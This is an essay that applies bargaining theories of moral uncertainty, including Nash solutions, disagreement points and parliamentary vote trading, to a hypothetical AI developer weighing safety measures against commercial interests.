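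Even an agreement with full safety would leave the delegate no say over the charity budget, because anything it could gain there is negligible compared with what it has already gained. Someone who believes in the non-endangerment theory could reasonably find this unfair, since they do care about the charity budget, just less than they care about safety.

The limiting formula also fails when safety isn't at stake. If no agreement acceptable to both sides raises s above s_d, the first factor is zero for all of them, so the formula ranks them all equally. Solving the problem with a finite M before letting M grow avoids this. With s fixed, M cancels again, and the delegates divide the secondary issues by maximising (t − t_d)ᵖ × (v − v_d)¹⁻ᵖ.

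### Taking the dangerous options off the table

Someone who takes the duty seriously may dislike bargaining over safety in increments and think the company should never have considered the dangerous plans. We could represent this view by deleting every option that violates the top priority and letting the delegates bargain over the rest. For a threshold delegate with a line at 1%, that means deleting every plan with a higher risk; for a minimiser, it means deleting every plan with s below 1.

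All the remaining plans are then equally good on the top priority, so the non-endangerment delegate can use t as its utility, and continuity is no longer a problem. But credence no longer affects how safe the company is. Leaders who gave the theory one chance in a billion would have to adopt every safety measure, just like leaders who were certain of it, which is fanaticism again. Their credence would only affect the secondary issues, and the delegate would get a share of those as well. If the delegate's line were so strict that no plan met it, there would be nothing left to bargain over.

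The company could delete options only on behalf of theories with at least 10% credence. That would avoid the one-in-a-billion case, but at 10% the non-endangerment theory would go from having no influence on safety to controlling it completely. The result would also depend on how the leaders counted theories. If they divided the theory's 20% among four versions, each would have 5%, and the company couldn't delete options for any of them. The leaders could avoid this by adding up the credences of all the theories that object to the same plan, but the jump at 10% would remain.

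Deleting options makes more sense when both delegates already reject them, as they would reject defrauding customers. It also suits a company that has firmly decided to put safety first, but the leaders in the running case are only 20% sure that they should.

### Defining the solution by threats

*On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) defines the Nash solution using only preferences. Suppose y is the proposed agreement. One party objects by demanding x instead and threatening steps that leave only a probability q of avoiding a breakdown. The threat is credible if that party prefers x with probability q, and disagreement otherwise, to y for certain. The other party can answer the objection if it would rather insist on y at the same risk of breakdown than accept x for certain. An agreement is the Nash solution if each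 party can answer every credible objection from the other.

When both parties have ordinary utility functions, this definition selects the same agreement as the product of gains. It also applies to some parties without such functions, which is why Rubinstein and colleagues prefer it. But Osborne and Rubinstein's proof that exactly one solution exists assumes continuous preferences, so we have to check the case of a lexical delegate separately.

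Suppose again that a = 10 and b = 5, that the two theories have equal credence, and that a breakdown would leave the company with no safety measures and the commercial delegate with v = 5. With t = 0, the commercial delegate's gain over a breakdown is 10(1 − s). Someone proposes s = 0.3. The non-endangerment delegate demands 0.6 and threatens a 45% chance of breakdown. The threat is credible because a 55% chance of 0.6 gives an expected safety share of 0.33, which is more than 0.3. The commercial delegate would gain 4 by giving in. Insisting on the original proposal would give it a 55% chance of gaining 7, for an expected gain of 3.85. It does better by giving in, so s = 0.3 is not the solution.

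At s = 0.5 the same demand fails. To make it credible, the non-endangerment delegate has to leave more than an 83% chance of avoiding a breakdown. The commercial delegate gains 5 from the proposal, and an 83% chance of that is worth about 4.2, so it would rather insist than accept 4.

More generally, the definition matches the limiting formula from the previous approach. Let y be the agreement that maximises (s − s_d) × (v − v_d). If the non-endangerment delegate demands twice its safety gain in y, its threat is credible only if q is at least a half. But an agreement with twice the safety gain can give the commercial delegate at most half its gain in y, since otherwise the product would be higher than y's. The commercial delegate would therefore rather insist on y. The same reasoning applies to any other multiple and to threats by the commercial delegate.

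Conversely, if some agreement x has a higher product than the one proposed, at least one party can choose a q that makes its demand for x credible and leaves the other party unable to counter it. The secondary issues affect the lexical delegate's choice only when two expected safety shares are exactly equal, and such ties never change the result. When safety isn't at stake, the delegate compares lotteries by t, so the definition also works there without M.

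This agreement between the two methods is some evidence that the limiting formula isn't an artefact of replacing a lexical delegate with a balancing one. But the definition treats the parties equally, and the developer's credences are 20% and 80%. To reproduce the exponents, the smaller party has to face a harder test. If a commercial threat leaves a probability q of agreement, the non-endangerment delegate must be willing to insist on y even when that probability is only q⁴. When the commercial delegate is tested, the probability is instead the fourth root of q. A 90% chance of agreement becomes a 66% chance for the smaller party and a 97% chance for the larger one. One could say that delegates with fewer seats are more exposed when talks break down, but it is hard to think of another reason for the change, except that it gives the desired exponents.

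### Position Maximin

Lloyd avoids the Nash solution. In the property rights approach, each moral theory owns a share of the agent's money and time in proportion to its credence and can trade with the others. Often one theory would pay more for some of another's working hours than the minimum the other would accept, so Lloyd needs a rule for setting the price. He chose one called Position Maximin because it works even for theories that lack the kind of utilities the Nash formula requires.

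The rule first discards every outcome that some party ranks below disagreement, and every outcome that could be improved for one party without making it worse for another. Lloyd calls the remaining outcomes imputations. Each party then scores each imputation by the fraction of all imputations that the party considers no better than it, counting the imputation itself. A party's favourite scores 1, and its least favourite of three scores 1/3. The rule chooses the imputation whose lowest score from any party is highest.

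In Lloyd's example, three parties choose among the imputations X, Y and Z.

| Party and its ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party: X, Y, Z | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second party: Z, Y, X | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Third party: Y, X, Z | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Lowest score | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Y wins. Lloyd describes a procedure that also selects Y. Each party starts by listing only its favourite outcome, and the parties lower their demands at the same rate until some outcome is on every list. In the example, the parties first list X, Z and Y. When each adds its second choice, Y is on all three lists and the bargaining stops.

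A lexical delegate can easily take part, since it only has to rank outcomes. With the numbers from the threat example, the imputations are all the agreements with t = 0 and a safety share s between 0 and 1. The non-endangerment delegate's score is s and the commercial delegate's is 1 − s, so the rule gives s = 0.5. This matches the Nash solution at equal credence.

Unlike the asymmetric Nash solution, however, the rule has no exponents, so with the disagreement point held fixed, it would still choose s = 0.5 if the leaders' credence in non-endangerment were 20%, or one in a billion. In Lloyd's theory, credence determines what each party owns before trading begins. When the options are indivisible, it determines each party's chance of winning a lottery to choose between them. Position Maximin can therefore reflect credence only if the disagreement point already does.

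The rule also depends on how we measure outcomes. According to *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014), Shapley showed in 1969 that no rule based only on the order of two parties' utilities can guarantee that both gain from bargaining. Position Maximin avoids this result by also using how much of the range of outcomes lies on either side of a proposal. Lloyd therefore assumes that every resource has a privileged scale, so that we should measure time in hours rather than the logarithm of hours.

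Safety has no obvious scale of this kind. Suppose the first two of ten measures would remove half of the avoidable risk. The halfway point is then two measures if the company scores its plans by the risk they remove, but five if it scores them by the number of measures.

A finite list of plans can be manipulated. With the same numbers, suppose the company has three plans, with safety shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Position Maximin picks the middle one, 0.5. If safety staff then add plans with shares of 0.95 and 1, the 0.9 plan is in the middle and wins, although it was already available. Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives rules this out, and at equal credence the Nash formula would choose 0.5 from either list. Lloyd claims only that Position Maximin is one promising option. For the developer, the limiting Nash formula seems better, because it keeps the influence of credence separate from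 the choice of disagreement point and gives nobody a reason to pad the list of plans.

### When the company can't draw lots

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow the agent to choose a lottery between any two options. This makes the set of possible results convex, meaning that every average of two available results is also available. The Nash formula then rates splitting a charity budget and staking all of it on the toss of a suitably weighted coin equally, but they doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy with the coin.

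The non-endangerment delegate has less reason to mind. If the company flipped a coin to decide whether to adopt all of the safety measures, the expected safety share would be 0.5, the same as with measures that certainly removed half of the avoidable risk, so a minimiser should be indifferent between the two. However, few companies would want to tell a regulator that they had made a security decision at random.

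Without lotteries, the formula can fail on a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the company must either delay a release for a year or go ahead now, and disagreement would be as bad for each delegate as the other's favourite. Each option leaves one delegate with no gain, so both products are zero and the formula can't choose between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with lotteries, the solution would be to give each side's favourite a chance equal to that side's credence, here a 20% chance of delay.

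The formula does give an answer if disagreement is worse than both options. Suppose each delegate's maximum gain is 1, and each gets 0.1 when the other wins. At 20% credence in non-endangerment, delaying scores 0.1 to the power 0.8, or 0.16, and going ahead scores 0.1 to the power 0.2, or 0.63. The company goes ahead, as it would at any credence in non-endangerment below 50%, so the formula here makes the same choice as the favourite-theory rule. But if a delay still left the commercial delegate with 0.6, delaying would score 0.66 and win, even at 20% credence.

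A compromise option can have the opposite effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two extreme options, each giving one theory 1 and the other 0, and a third that gives both 0.7. Disagreement gives both 0. With lotteries, the compromise is chosen with certainty when each theory's credence is between 30% and 70%. If the compromise were a three-month delay, then at the developer's 20% the solution would be a lottery with a one-third chance of releasing now and a two-thirds chance of waiting three months. Without lotteries, the company would wait three months at any positive credence in non-endangerment, even one in a billion, because each alternative gives one delegate no gain and so makes the product zero. This result is fanatical, though it depends on a disagreement point that gives each delegate no more than its worst option.

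Two plans can also tie for the highest product. The solution is then a set of plans, and Nakada and Nakamura show how to restate the axioms to allow for this. Instead of Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives, they discuss one from Kenneth Arrow. Under Arrow's condition, if a list of plans is shortened and some of the chosen plans remain, those are exactly the plans to choose from the shorter list.

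Companies can often avoid lotteries by negotiating over several decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing does. If she applies the formula to each decision separately, the result is a coin flip for each. If she applies it to both together, the result is to let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which follows each theory on the decision that matters more under it.

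Similarly, a developer with ten separate safety measures could adopt two or three of them instead of drawing lots over each one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still consider it a serious problem for their approach that the result depends on which decisions one groups together. Ideally, the bargain would cover every decision the company will ever make, but that is impossible, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

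## Choosing what happens if the delegates do not agree

Before the developer's leaders can use the Nash formula, they have to choose a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree, like a strike in a pay dispute. This choice can greatly change the result, because a delegate that would lose little from a breakdown can hold out for more. With credences and preferences held fixed, the main candidates for the disagreement point give safety shares ranging from 0 to 1.

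### Solving the running case

The numbers are again invented. The credence in non-endangerment is still p = 0.2, but the ratio b/a is now 5, so losing every secondary issue would be five times as bad for the commercial delegate as full safety. This ratio depends on which decisions the leaders put on the agenda together. With a = 1 and b = 5, the commercial delegate's payoff is v = (1 − s) + 5(1 − t), which is at most 6. In the best agreement, the non-endangerment delegate concedes every secondary issue, so t = 0 and the commercial delegate gets 6 − s.

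Let L be the safety share at the disagreement point. The non-endangerment delegate accepts nothing below L. Let U be the share at which the commercial delegate would do no better than in a breakdown. Its gain from an agreement is then U − s, and the formula maximises

(s − L)⁰·² × (U − s)⁰·⁸.

At the maximum, a tiny increase in s raises the first factor by the same proportion as it lowers the second. This means that 0.2/(s − L) = 0.8/(U − s), which gives

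s = L + 0.2(U − L).

The agreement lies a fifth of the way from L to U, or a fraction p of the way for other credences. U can be greater than 1, because the commercial delegate may fear a breakdown so much that it would give up more than full safety requires to avoid one. If the formula gives a value of s above 1, the company adopts full safety. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that, for two options and the lotteries between them, the Nash formula gives the available result closest to the ideal point on the extended line.

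### Drawing a dictator at random

At the random dictator point, the company draws one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows it in every decision. The same thing would happen in a parliament that uses proportional chances voting, the rule Newberry and Ord favour, if the delegates made no deal. Each delegate would vote for its own favourite plan, and the non-endangerment delegate's plan would have a 20% chance of winning.

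If the non-endangerment delegate won the draw, it would adopt every safety measure and also settle every secondary issue its own way, leaving the commercial delegate with 0. If the commercial delegate won, it would adopt no disputed measures and get 6. The expected safety share is therefore 0.2, and the commercial delegate's expected payoff is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. That makes L = 0.2 and U = 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, so

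s = 0.2 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.40.

The same steps with letters in place of numbers give s = p + p²(b/a).

The draw would give the non-endangerment delegate a fifth of the secondary issues on average. That fifth is worth 1 unit to the commercial delegate, which gets it back by accepting extra safety measures that reduce its total by 0.2. The commercial delegate ends up with 5.6 units instead of 4.8, and the non-endangerment delegate's share of the attainable safety doubles to 40%. This leaves open whether 40% is too much for a theory with 20% credence.

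The second half of that 40% depends on the delegate having some preference about the secondary issues. Suppose it cared only about safety and, after winning the draw, would leave those issues to the commercial delegate. The commercial delegate would then expect 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 from a breakdown, U would be 0.2, and s would fall to 0.2. A delegate with even the slightest preference about office locations therefore gets twice as much safety as one with none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random dictator point isn't well defined when several options tie for best under one theory but are not all equally good under another. Here, the way the tie is broken changes the outcome by 20% of the attainable safety.

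Lloyd objects that a random draw also penalises risk-averse theories. In his example, a theory with 60% credence implies that donations should go to global health, and that a certain 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. This theory gets only half the money under the Nash formula. A cautious commercial delegate would be penalised too. If its utility were the square root of v, s would rise from 0.40 to about 0.62. A company that fears bankruptcy might well have such a delegate, and it is odd that this fear should make it owe the public more.

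### Each side's worst outcome

A second candidate gives each delegate the worst result it could get from any available option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the anti-utopia point. It is attractive because it treats all theories alike without using a lottery or existing plans, and it measures each theory's gains over the full range of its possible results.

The non-endangerment delegate's worst result is s = 0. The commercial delegate's worst result is a payoff of 0, when it loses on safety and on every secondary issue. So L = 0, U = 6 and s = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1, so the non-endangerment delegate gets full safety. In general, s = p(1 + b/a), capped at 1. At 20% credence, the non-endangerment delegate gets full safety whenever the secondary issues matter at least four times as much to the commercial delegate as safety does. With the random dictator point, they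 would have to matter at least 20 times as much as safety.

The result is so favourable because the two worst outcomes can't happen together, since one requires no safety and the other requires full safety. The commercial delegate bargains as if it would certainly lose every secondary issue in a breakdown, although the other side has only a fifth of the credence and barely cares about those issues.

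Options that neither delegate would ever choose can also change the result. Suppose there are no secondary issues, so that the commercial delegate's payoff runs from 0 to 1 and s = 0.2. Now add the option of skipping all the safety measures and burning the company's cash, which would give the commercial delegate −1. This lowers the commercial delegate's worst payoff, so U rises from 1 to 2 and s doubles to 0.4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest considering only efficient options, which excludes this one. This restriction doesn't change the answer in the running case, because the commercial delegate's worst outcome there is the non-endangerment delegate's favourite and is therefore efficient.

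### Doing nothing

In real negotiations, the disagreement point is often what happens if nobody signs anything. The leaders could likewise use what the company will do if they make no decision. This is useful because it is a fact they can look up.

Suppose the company has scheduled a launch with none of the disputed safety measures, and its existing plans settle the secondary issues as the commercial delegate would like. A breakdown then gives that delegate its maximum of 6, so it has no reason to concede anything, and s = 0. If existing plans instead settled half of the secondary issues the other way, a breakdown would give it only 3.5, so U would be 2.5 and s would be 0.5. The safety of the model would therefore depend on what the company had already decided about secondary issues such as university discounts.

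Suppose instead that the company never launches a model without a signed agreement. Staying off the market removes all the danger the model would create, so the non-endangerment delegate already has s = 1. It won't accept a lower s in exchange for concessions on any number of secondary issues. The company therefore doesn't launch, whether the delegate's credence is 20% or one in a billion, and the delegates have only the secondary issues left to discuss.

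Whether the parliament chooses no safety or full safety thus depends on one sentence in the company's release policy. A manager could get the outcome they wanted just by rewriting that sentence. A company may have good reasons to hold back a model until its leaders agree, but those reasons concern safety, which the delegates are supposed to be weighing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another fixed default, the option that is best on non-moral grounds. For most companies that would presumably be the most profitable launch, which again gives s = 0.

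### Giving each theory its own property

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a market instead of a parliament. In their moral marketplace theory, as in Lloyd's property rights approach, each moral theory's representative gets a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the outcome if each representative spends its share on its own priorities.

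In one of their cases, Jane is unsure whether to give her fortune to deworming abroad or to soup kitchens in her home town. The delegates for the two options have nothing to offer each other, so each funds the one it favours, and Jane splits the money in proportion to her credences, which is the result their approach was designed to capture.

Suppose the developer's decisions were all about dividing a budget of 6 units, with 1 needed for full safety and 5 for the secondary issues. The non-endangerment delegate would own a fifth of the budget, or 1.2 units. It could pay for every safety measure and have 0.2 left over, so s would be 1 without any bargaining. The commercial delegate would have 4.8 units, the same amount it would expect from the random dictator's draw. The non-endangerment delegate could spend its whole share on safety without permission, whereas a one-in-five chance of deciding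 everything would spread its influence over issues it hardly cares about.

A company can't always divide a decision this way. For choices between separate options, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in their theory. The winner decides what the agent does, but must honor any contracts signed before the draw.

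Contracts between representatives can sometimes make the draw unnecessary. In one example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent can save either group completely, or leave both shafts open and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The agent is split equally between two theories. The first counts a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the second counts it a quarter as much. A coin toss between the shafts has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both open has a value of 18 on the first and 9 on the second, so the representatives agree to do that whoever wins the draw.

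No such contract is possible in the trolley case. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. The push would kill George. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. Each theory's representative cares only about the probability that the agent pushes, so neither can gain except at the other's expense. The representative that favours pushing therefore keeps its 10% chance of deciding, and there is a 10% chance that the agent kills George despite being 90% sure that it is wrong.

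One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the draw will take place, but the agent then does whatever the representatives' bargain makes most likely. The agent would leave George alone. But when no compromise is possible, this gives a theory with 10% credence no influence, as the favourite-theory rule would.

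For the developer, the lottery tickets create the same disagreement point as the random dictator, with L = 0.2 and U = 1.2. But Kaczmarek and colleagues use the original Nash formula, without credences as exponents, which puts the agreement halfway between L and U, at s = 0.70. If safety consists of many separate measures, the company can adopt enough of them to remove 70% of the avoidable risk. If the company can only launch or not launch, 0.70 means a 70% chance of not launching, and Kaczmarek and colleagues' alternative makes not launching certain. With credences as exponents, the chance of not launching would be 40%, and the same alternative would have the company launch.

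Lloyd adds that when a resource comes in indivisible units, the agent should hold a separate draw for each unit. With ten equally useful safety measures, a single draw would give the non-endangerment delegate all ten or none. Separate draws would usually give it between one and three, and with smaller and more numerous measures its share would be close to 20%. The expected safety share is 20% either way, so a lexical delegate is indifferent, but separate draws would partly answer the complaint about risk-averse theories.

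### The candidates compared

Every value in the table is for p = 0.2, and the maximum possible value is 1. The values for a launch as planned are based on the assumption that existing plans give the commercial delegate all the secondary issues.

| Disagreement point | Safety share in general | With b/a = 5 | With no secondary issues (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | p + p²(b/a) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
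| Each side's worst outcome | p(1 + b/a) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing: launch as planned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing: no launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marketplace, single budget | p(1 + b/a) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Marketplace, lottery tickets | p + p(b/a)/2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Without secondary issues, every candidate except doing nothing gives the delegate a safety share equal to its credence. Those candidates lead to different results only because they change how much the delegate can get in exchange for issues that matter more to the other side.

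### Two delegates who will not trade

So far the commercial delegate has been willing to accept a safer launch in return for other things. If it were as stubborn as its opponent, it might think that the company's whole purpose is to release its models without delay or restriction, and that no number of favourable decisions about offices or prices could make up for any loss on this point.

Neither delegate will then make concessions on the safety share in exchange for gains on the secondary issues. The random dictator point gives an expected safety share of 0.2, so the non-endangerment delegate rejects any agreement with a lower share and the commercial delegate rejects any with a higher one. The only share both accept is s = p = 0.2. The worst-outcome point gives the same answer, because the formula reduces to maximising s⁰·² × (1 − s)⁰·⁸. In the general formulas, this kind of commercial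 delegate is the limit as b/a falls to zero.

George's case has the same structure, since his two representatives also have nothing to exchange. The non-endangerment delegate's extra safety in the running case therefore depends on the other delegate being more flexible. If the commercial theory also became uncompromising, the company would become less safe, even though nobody's credence had changed. But the commercial delegate would lose, on average, a fifth of the secondary issues, which it could have had by agreeing to a slightly safer launch.

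### When an improbable theory gets everything

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out exactly when a theory with low credence gets its way completely. Suppose the agent can choose A, B or a lottery between them. Theory 1, which has high credence, prefers A, and theory 2, which has low credence, prefers B. Let u₁ and u₂ be their utilities, p₁ and p₂ the credences, and d the disagreement point. If both theories prefer B to a breakdown, the Nash formula selects B outright when

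p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(B) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))].

Theory 2 wins if the product on the right is smaller than the ratio of the credences on the left. The first fraction is how much worse B is than A for theory 1, divided by how much better B is than a breakdown for theory 1. It is small if, for theory 1, B is only slightly worse than A but a breakdown is disastrous. The second fraction is how much better B is than a breakdown for theory 2, divided by how much better B is than A for theory 2. It is small if a breakdown is nearly as good as B for theory 2.

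In the running case, let A be no safety and B full safety, with the commercial delegate winning every secondary issue in both. The ratio of the credences is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With the worst-outcome point, the commercial delegate loses 1 in moving from A to B, and B is still 5 better for it than a breakdown, so the first fraction is 1/5, or 0.2. The second fraction is 1, so the product is 0.2. This is below 0.25, so the non-endangerment delegate wins outright. With the random dictator point, B is only 0.2 better for the commercial delegate than a breakdown. The fractions are then 5 and 0.8, and their product is 4. This is far above 0.25, so the non-endangerment delegate falls well short of winning outright.

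Under the worst-outcome point, a lexical delegate with 1% credence would get full safety only if the commercial delegate valued the secondary issues 99 times as much as safety. Under the random dictator point, the ratio would have to be 9,900. Neither point therefore rules out complete victory for an improbable theory, though the second makes it very unlikely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unsurprising that a theory in a weak bargaining position should lose, however high its credence, but they add that this won't reassure anyone who objects to fanaticism. The weak position results from the choice of disagreement point.

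### Can anything except the results justify the choice?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as an adjustable part of the theory and suggest choosing one that makes the theory as a whole satisfactory. Lloyd thinks it should instead follow from the idea that motivated the theory, as a fair share of resources follows from the idea of property.

The leaders could first judge the candidates by their results in easier cases. Judging them by the developer's safety share looks circular, because nobody knows in advance whether it ought to be 0.4 or 1, and the leaders were hoping to learn that from the theory. It seems clear that a plan to burn the company's cash shouldn't affect how safe its models are, and that a theory with a one-in-a-billion credence shouldn't be able to stop a launch merely because of the wording of a policy. These tests count against the unrestricted worst-outcome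 point and against doing nothing. The random dictator, the restricted worst-outcome point and both versions of the marketplace remain, and they still give safety shares from 0.40 to 1.

Appealing to the motivating idea doesn't settle which disagreement point to use either. The random dictator point follows naturally from a parliament with proportional chances voting, but Newberry and Ord favour that rule partly because it protects minorities from the tyranny of the majority. Under majority voting, the commercial delegate would get everything if bargaining broke down, and s would be 0. Kaczmarek and colleagues derive their disagreement point from property rights, but they say the inspiration for their approach was the intuition that donors should split their money in proportion to their credences. Both choices of institution therefore depend partly on a view about which results are right.

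Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers why a more likely theory shouldn't overpower a less likely one. He answers that each theory is entitled to its share of the agent's present and future resources. A theory that imposed its will today would find the other uncooperative later, when it wanted something in return. This works only if the weaker theory will control something later. If the commercial delegate can outvote its opponent on every future decision too, it has no reason to fear retaliation. The argument therefore depends on the entitlement, which is what needed justifying. Plant concedes that one can adjust the metaphor to get different outcomes, and asks only for some rationale for each adjustment.

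For the developer, the random dictator point seems to have the best rationale. Many of the developer's decisions aren't about dividing a budget, so they can't be settled by giving each theory a share of the money. Giving a theory a one-in-five chance of deciding is also a fairly literal way to reflect a one-in-five chance that it is right, and it guarantees the non-endangerment delegate an expected safety share of at least 0.2, whatever the company had planned. The developer must still choose between 0.40 and 0.70, which share this disagreement point and differ only in the exponents. The lower figure results from counting credence twice, once in the draw and again in the bargaining. Someone who thinks of the theories as property owners may find the second count unfair, since owners with unequal wealth can still split the gains from a trade equally. The second count is harder to avoid in a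 parliament where 20 delegates face 80 and each delegate's gain counts equally.

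## Trading votes on secondary issues

The Nash formula selects an agreement but doesn't describe how the delegates reach it. In the parliament that Bostrom sketched, they trade votes, so a theory's delegates, even if few, can win on the issues that matter most to them by conceding others. A lexical delegate seems well suited to this, because it will trade its vote on any secondary issue for the smallest gain in safety. How much safety it can get depends on how much the other side wants those votes and on which decisions the parliament makes together.

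### What the minority has to sell

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before the vote, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise, which is why Newberry and Ord don't call the rule a random dictatorship.

Under proportional chances voting, every vote adds to an option's chance of winning. The non-endangerment delegate has 20 of the 100 votes on each motion. If it gives them to the commercial delegate on a pricing decision, the commercial delegate's chance of winning rises from 80% to 100%. Under majority rule those 20 votes would make no difference, since 80 are already enough to win. Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage of proportional chances voting that even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority.

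A minority still needs something to offer in exchange for votes. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that adds vertebrates, 10% in one that adds all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. Newberry and Ord judge that her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But Kira would enjoy the curry slightly less than the other meals, so the 40 human-welfare delegates rank it last. They have no obvious reason to vote for it unless another delegate offers them a concession on a different decision.

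A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* described an agent that faces only one decision. On one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B, while on a slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. Another contributor suggested adding dummy bills that the delegates believe are real, but admitted that this was ugly.

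### The price of full safety

Suppose the non-endangerment delegate offers all its votes on secondary issues in return for all the commercial delegate's votes on safety. As before, full safety would cost the commercial delegate a, and losing every secondary issue would cost it b. The trade raises its chance of winning each secondary issue by p, which is worth pb in total. It also gives up its 1 − p chance of blocking the safety measures, which costs it (1 − p)a. It accepts only if pb is at least (1 − p)a, or

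b/a ≥ (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is the odds against the non-endangerment theory. At 20% credence it is 4, so the secondary issues must matter at least four times as much to the commercial delegate as safety does. At 10% credence it is 9, and at 1% it is 99.

Counting votes gives the same answer. The non-endangerment delegate needs 80 more votes on safety and can trade away 20 on each secondary issue. If the two sides swap votes one for one, it needs four secondary issues that each matter as much to the commercial delegate as safety does. A theory with 1% credence needs 99 more votes and can trade away only one on each issue, so it would need 99 such issues.

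With the running case's ratio of 5, the commercial delegate would accept, because it gets 5 with the deal and expects 4.8 without one. If the ratio were 2, the non-endangerment delegate's secondary votes would be worth as much as 40 votes on safety, which would bring its total to 60.

These figures are the most that the commercial delegate would concede. The non-endangerment delegate would accept far less, giving up every secondary vote for one vote on safety, because that raises its expected safety share from 0.20 to 0.21. At a ratio of 5, both delegates therefore prefer any safety share from 0.21 to 1 over no deal. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer would yield a share of 1 if the non-endangerment delegate made it and 0.21 if the commercial delegate did. The credence-weighted Nash formula gives 0.40. Refusing to trade safety away doesn't make the non-endangerment delegate a tough negotiator,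 because it would give up all its secondary votes for even a small gain in safety.

A lexical delegate that trades votes on secondary issues still does better than one that refuses to bargain at all. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested modelling deontological theories as blocs that always vote for the one right option and can't be persuaded to do otherwise. Such a bloc would keep its 20% chance on every motion but never get more.

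The more votes the delegate can trade away, the more safety it can get in return, so it has a reason to invent disagreements. It might have no view about what to charge universities, for example, but threaten to vote for ruinous prices unless the commercial delegate concedes something on safety. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail among delegates but said he and Ord had no full specification of it. One workable rule would let a delegate trade only votes it would otherwise cast against the other delegate because of its own moral views. In the formula, b would then cover only genuine disagreements. A lexical delegate has some of these, since it uses its secondary values to break ties.

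### A lottery that never takes place

In both Bostrom's proposal and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but "unbeknownst to the delegates", as Bostrom puts it, the agent then does whatever got the most votes. This is supposed to preserve the incentive to compromise without the risk that an option almost everyone rejects will win. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would notice the deception over time, but they say we can stipulate that these delegates don't know, since they are imaginary.

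If the 80 commercial delegates knew the real rule, they would concede nothing, win every vote and get the full 6 units. The deals described above leave them with between 5 and 5.79. All of the minority's influence therefore comes from the stipulation that the majority is mistaken about how the parliament decides.

The mistake also has strange effects when a trade moves only some of the votes. Suppose the safety measures come as a single package, and the non-endangerment delegate trades all its secondary votes for 20 votes on that package. It now has 40 votes and believes it has a 40% chance of winning. The other side has 60, so the company rejects the package, and the delegate has given up everything else for nothing. If it had bought 31 votes, it would have had 51 and won. The commercial delegate would have agreed to that trade at any ratio b/a of 1.55 or more, thinking that it was giving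 up only a 31% chance of getting its way on safety. It would have lost the whole issue for well under half of what it is supposed to receive for conceding full safety.

The delegates can avoid this by writing the compromise into the motion. If all 100 agree to vote for a plan that removes 40% of the avoidable risk, the plan wins under either rule. That works when safety consists of many separate measures. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to release a model, the minority needs more than half of the votes, so it gains nothing from trading for votes if it still falls short of a majority.

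Nobody is really deceived, so the stipulation isn't dishonest, but it is hard to see why a negotiation based on a false belief should tell anyone what to do. The best reply is probably that the procedure doesn't need the false belief. We can describe the same procedure as bargaining from the random dictator point, followed by a rule that replaces any remaining lottery with its most likely result. Kaczmarek and colleagues' second method for choices between separate options has this form, and its delegates can know what will happen to the lottery if we treat the random dictator point as their starting entitlement.

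The rounding rule then needs its own defense. The company's leaders could reasonably let the larger side win every deadlock over a choice of office. That is less attractive when the deadlock is over a release that a theory with 20% credence considers a grave wrong, because the reason for setting up a parliament was to give such a theory some influence.

### What happens when people trade votes

Legislators have long traded votes. The practice has a bad reputation, though some scholars think it makes the traders better off. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows that both views can be right, because a trade that helps the two people who make it can harm everyone else. Occasional trading is probably good for the group, but when everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off.

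Vote trades that benefit both traders can together leave everyone worse off. Suppose three committee members vote on six motions by majority rule. On each motion, one member is in the minority and would gain 3 from winning, while the other two would gain 2 each. Every member is in the minority twice. If they all vote sincerely, each wins four motions and gets 8. But suppose each pair makes a deal in which each supports the other on one motion where the other is in the minority. Each trader gains 3 and gives up 2, while the third member loses 2 on each of the two motions. After all three deals, each member wins only the two motions where they were in the minority, and gets 6.

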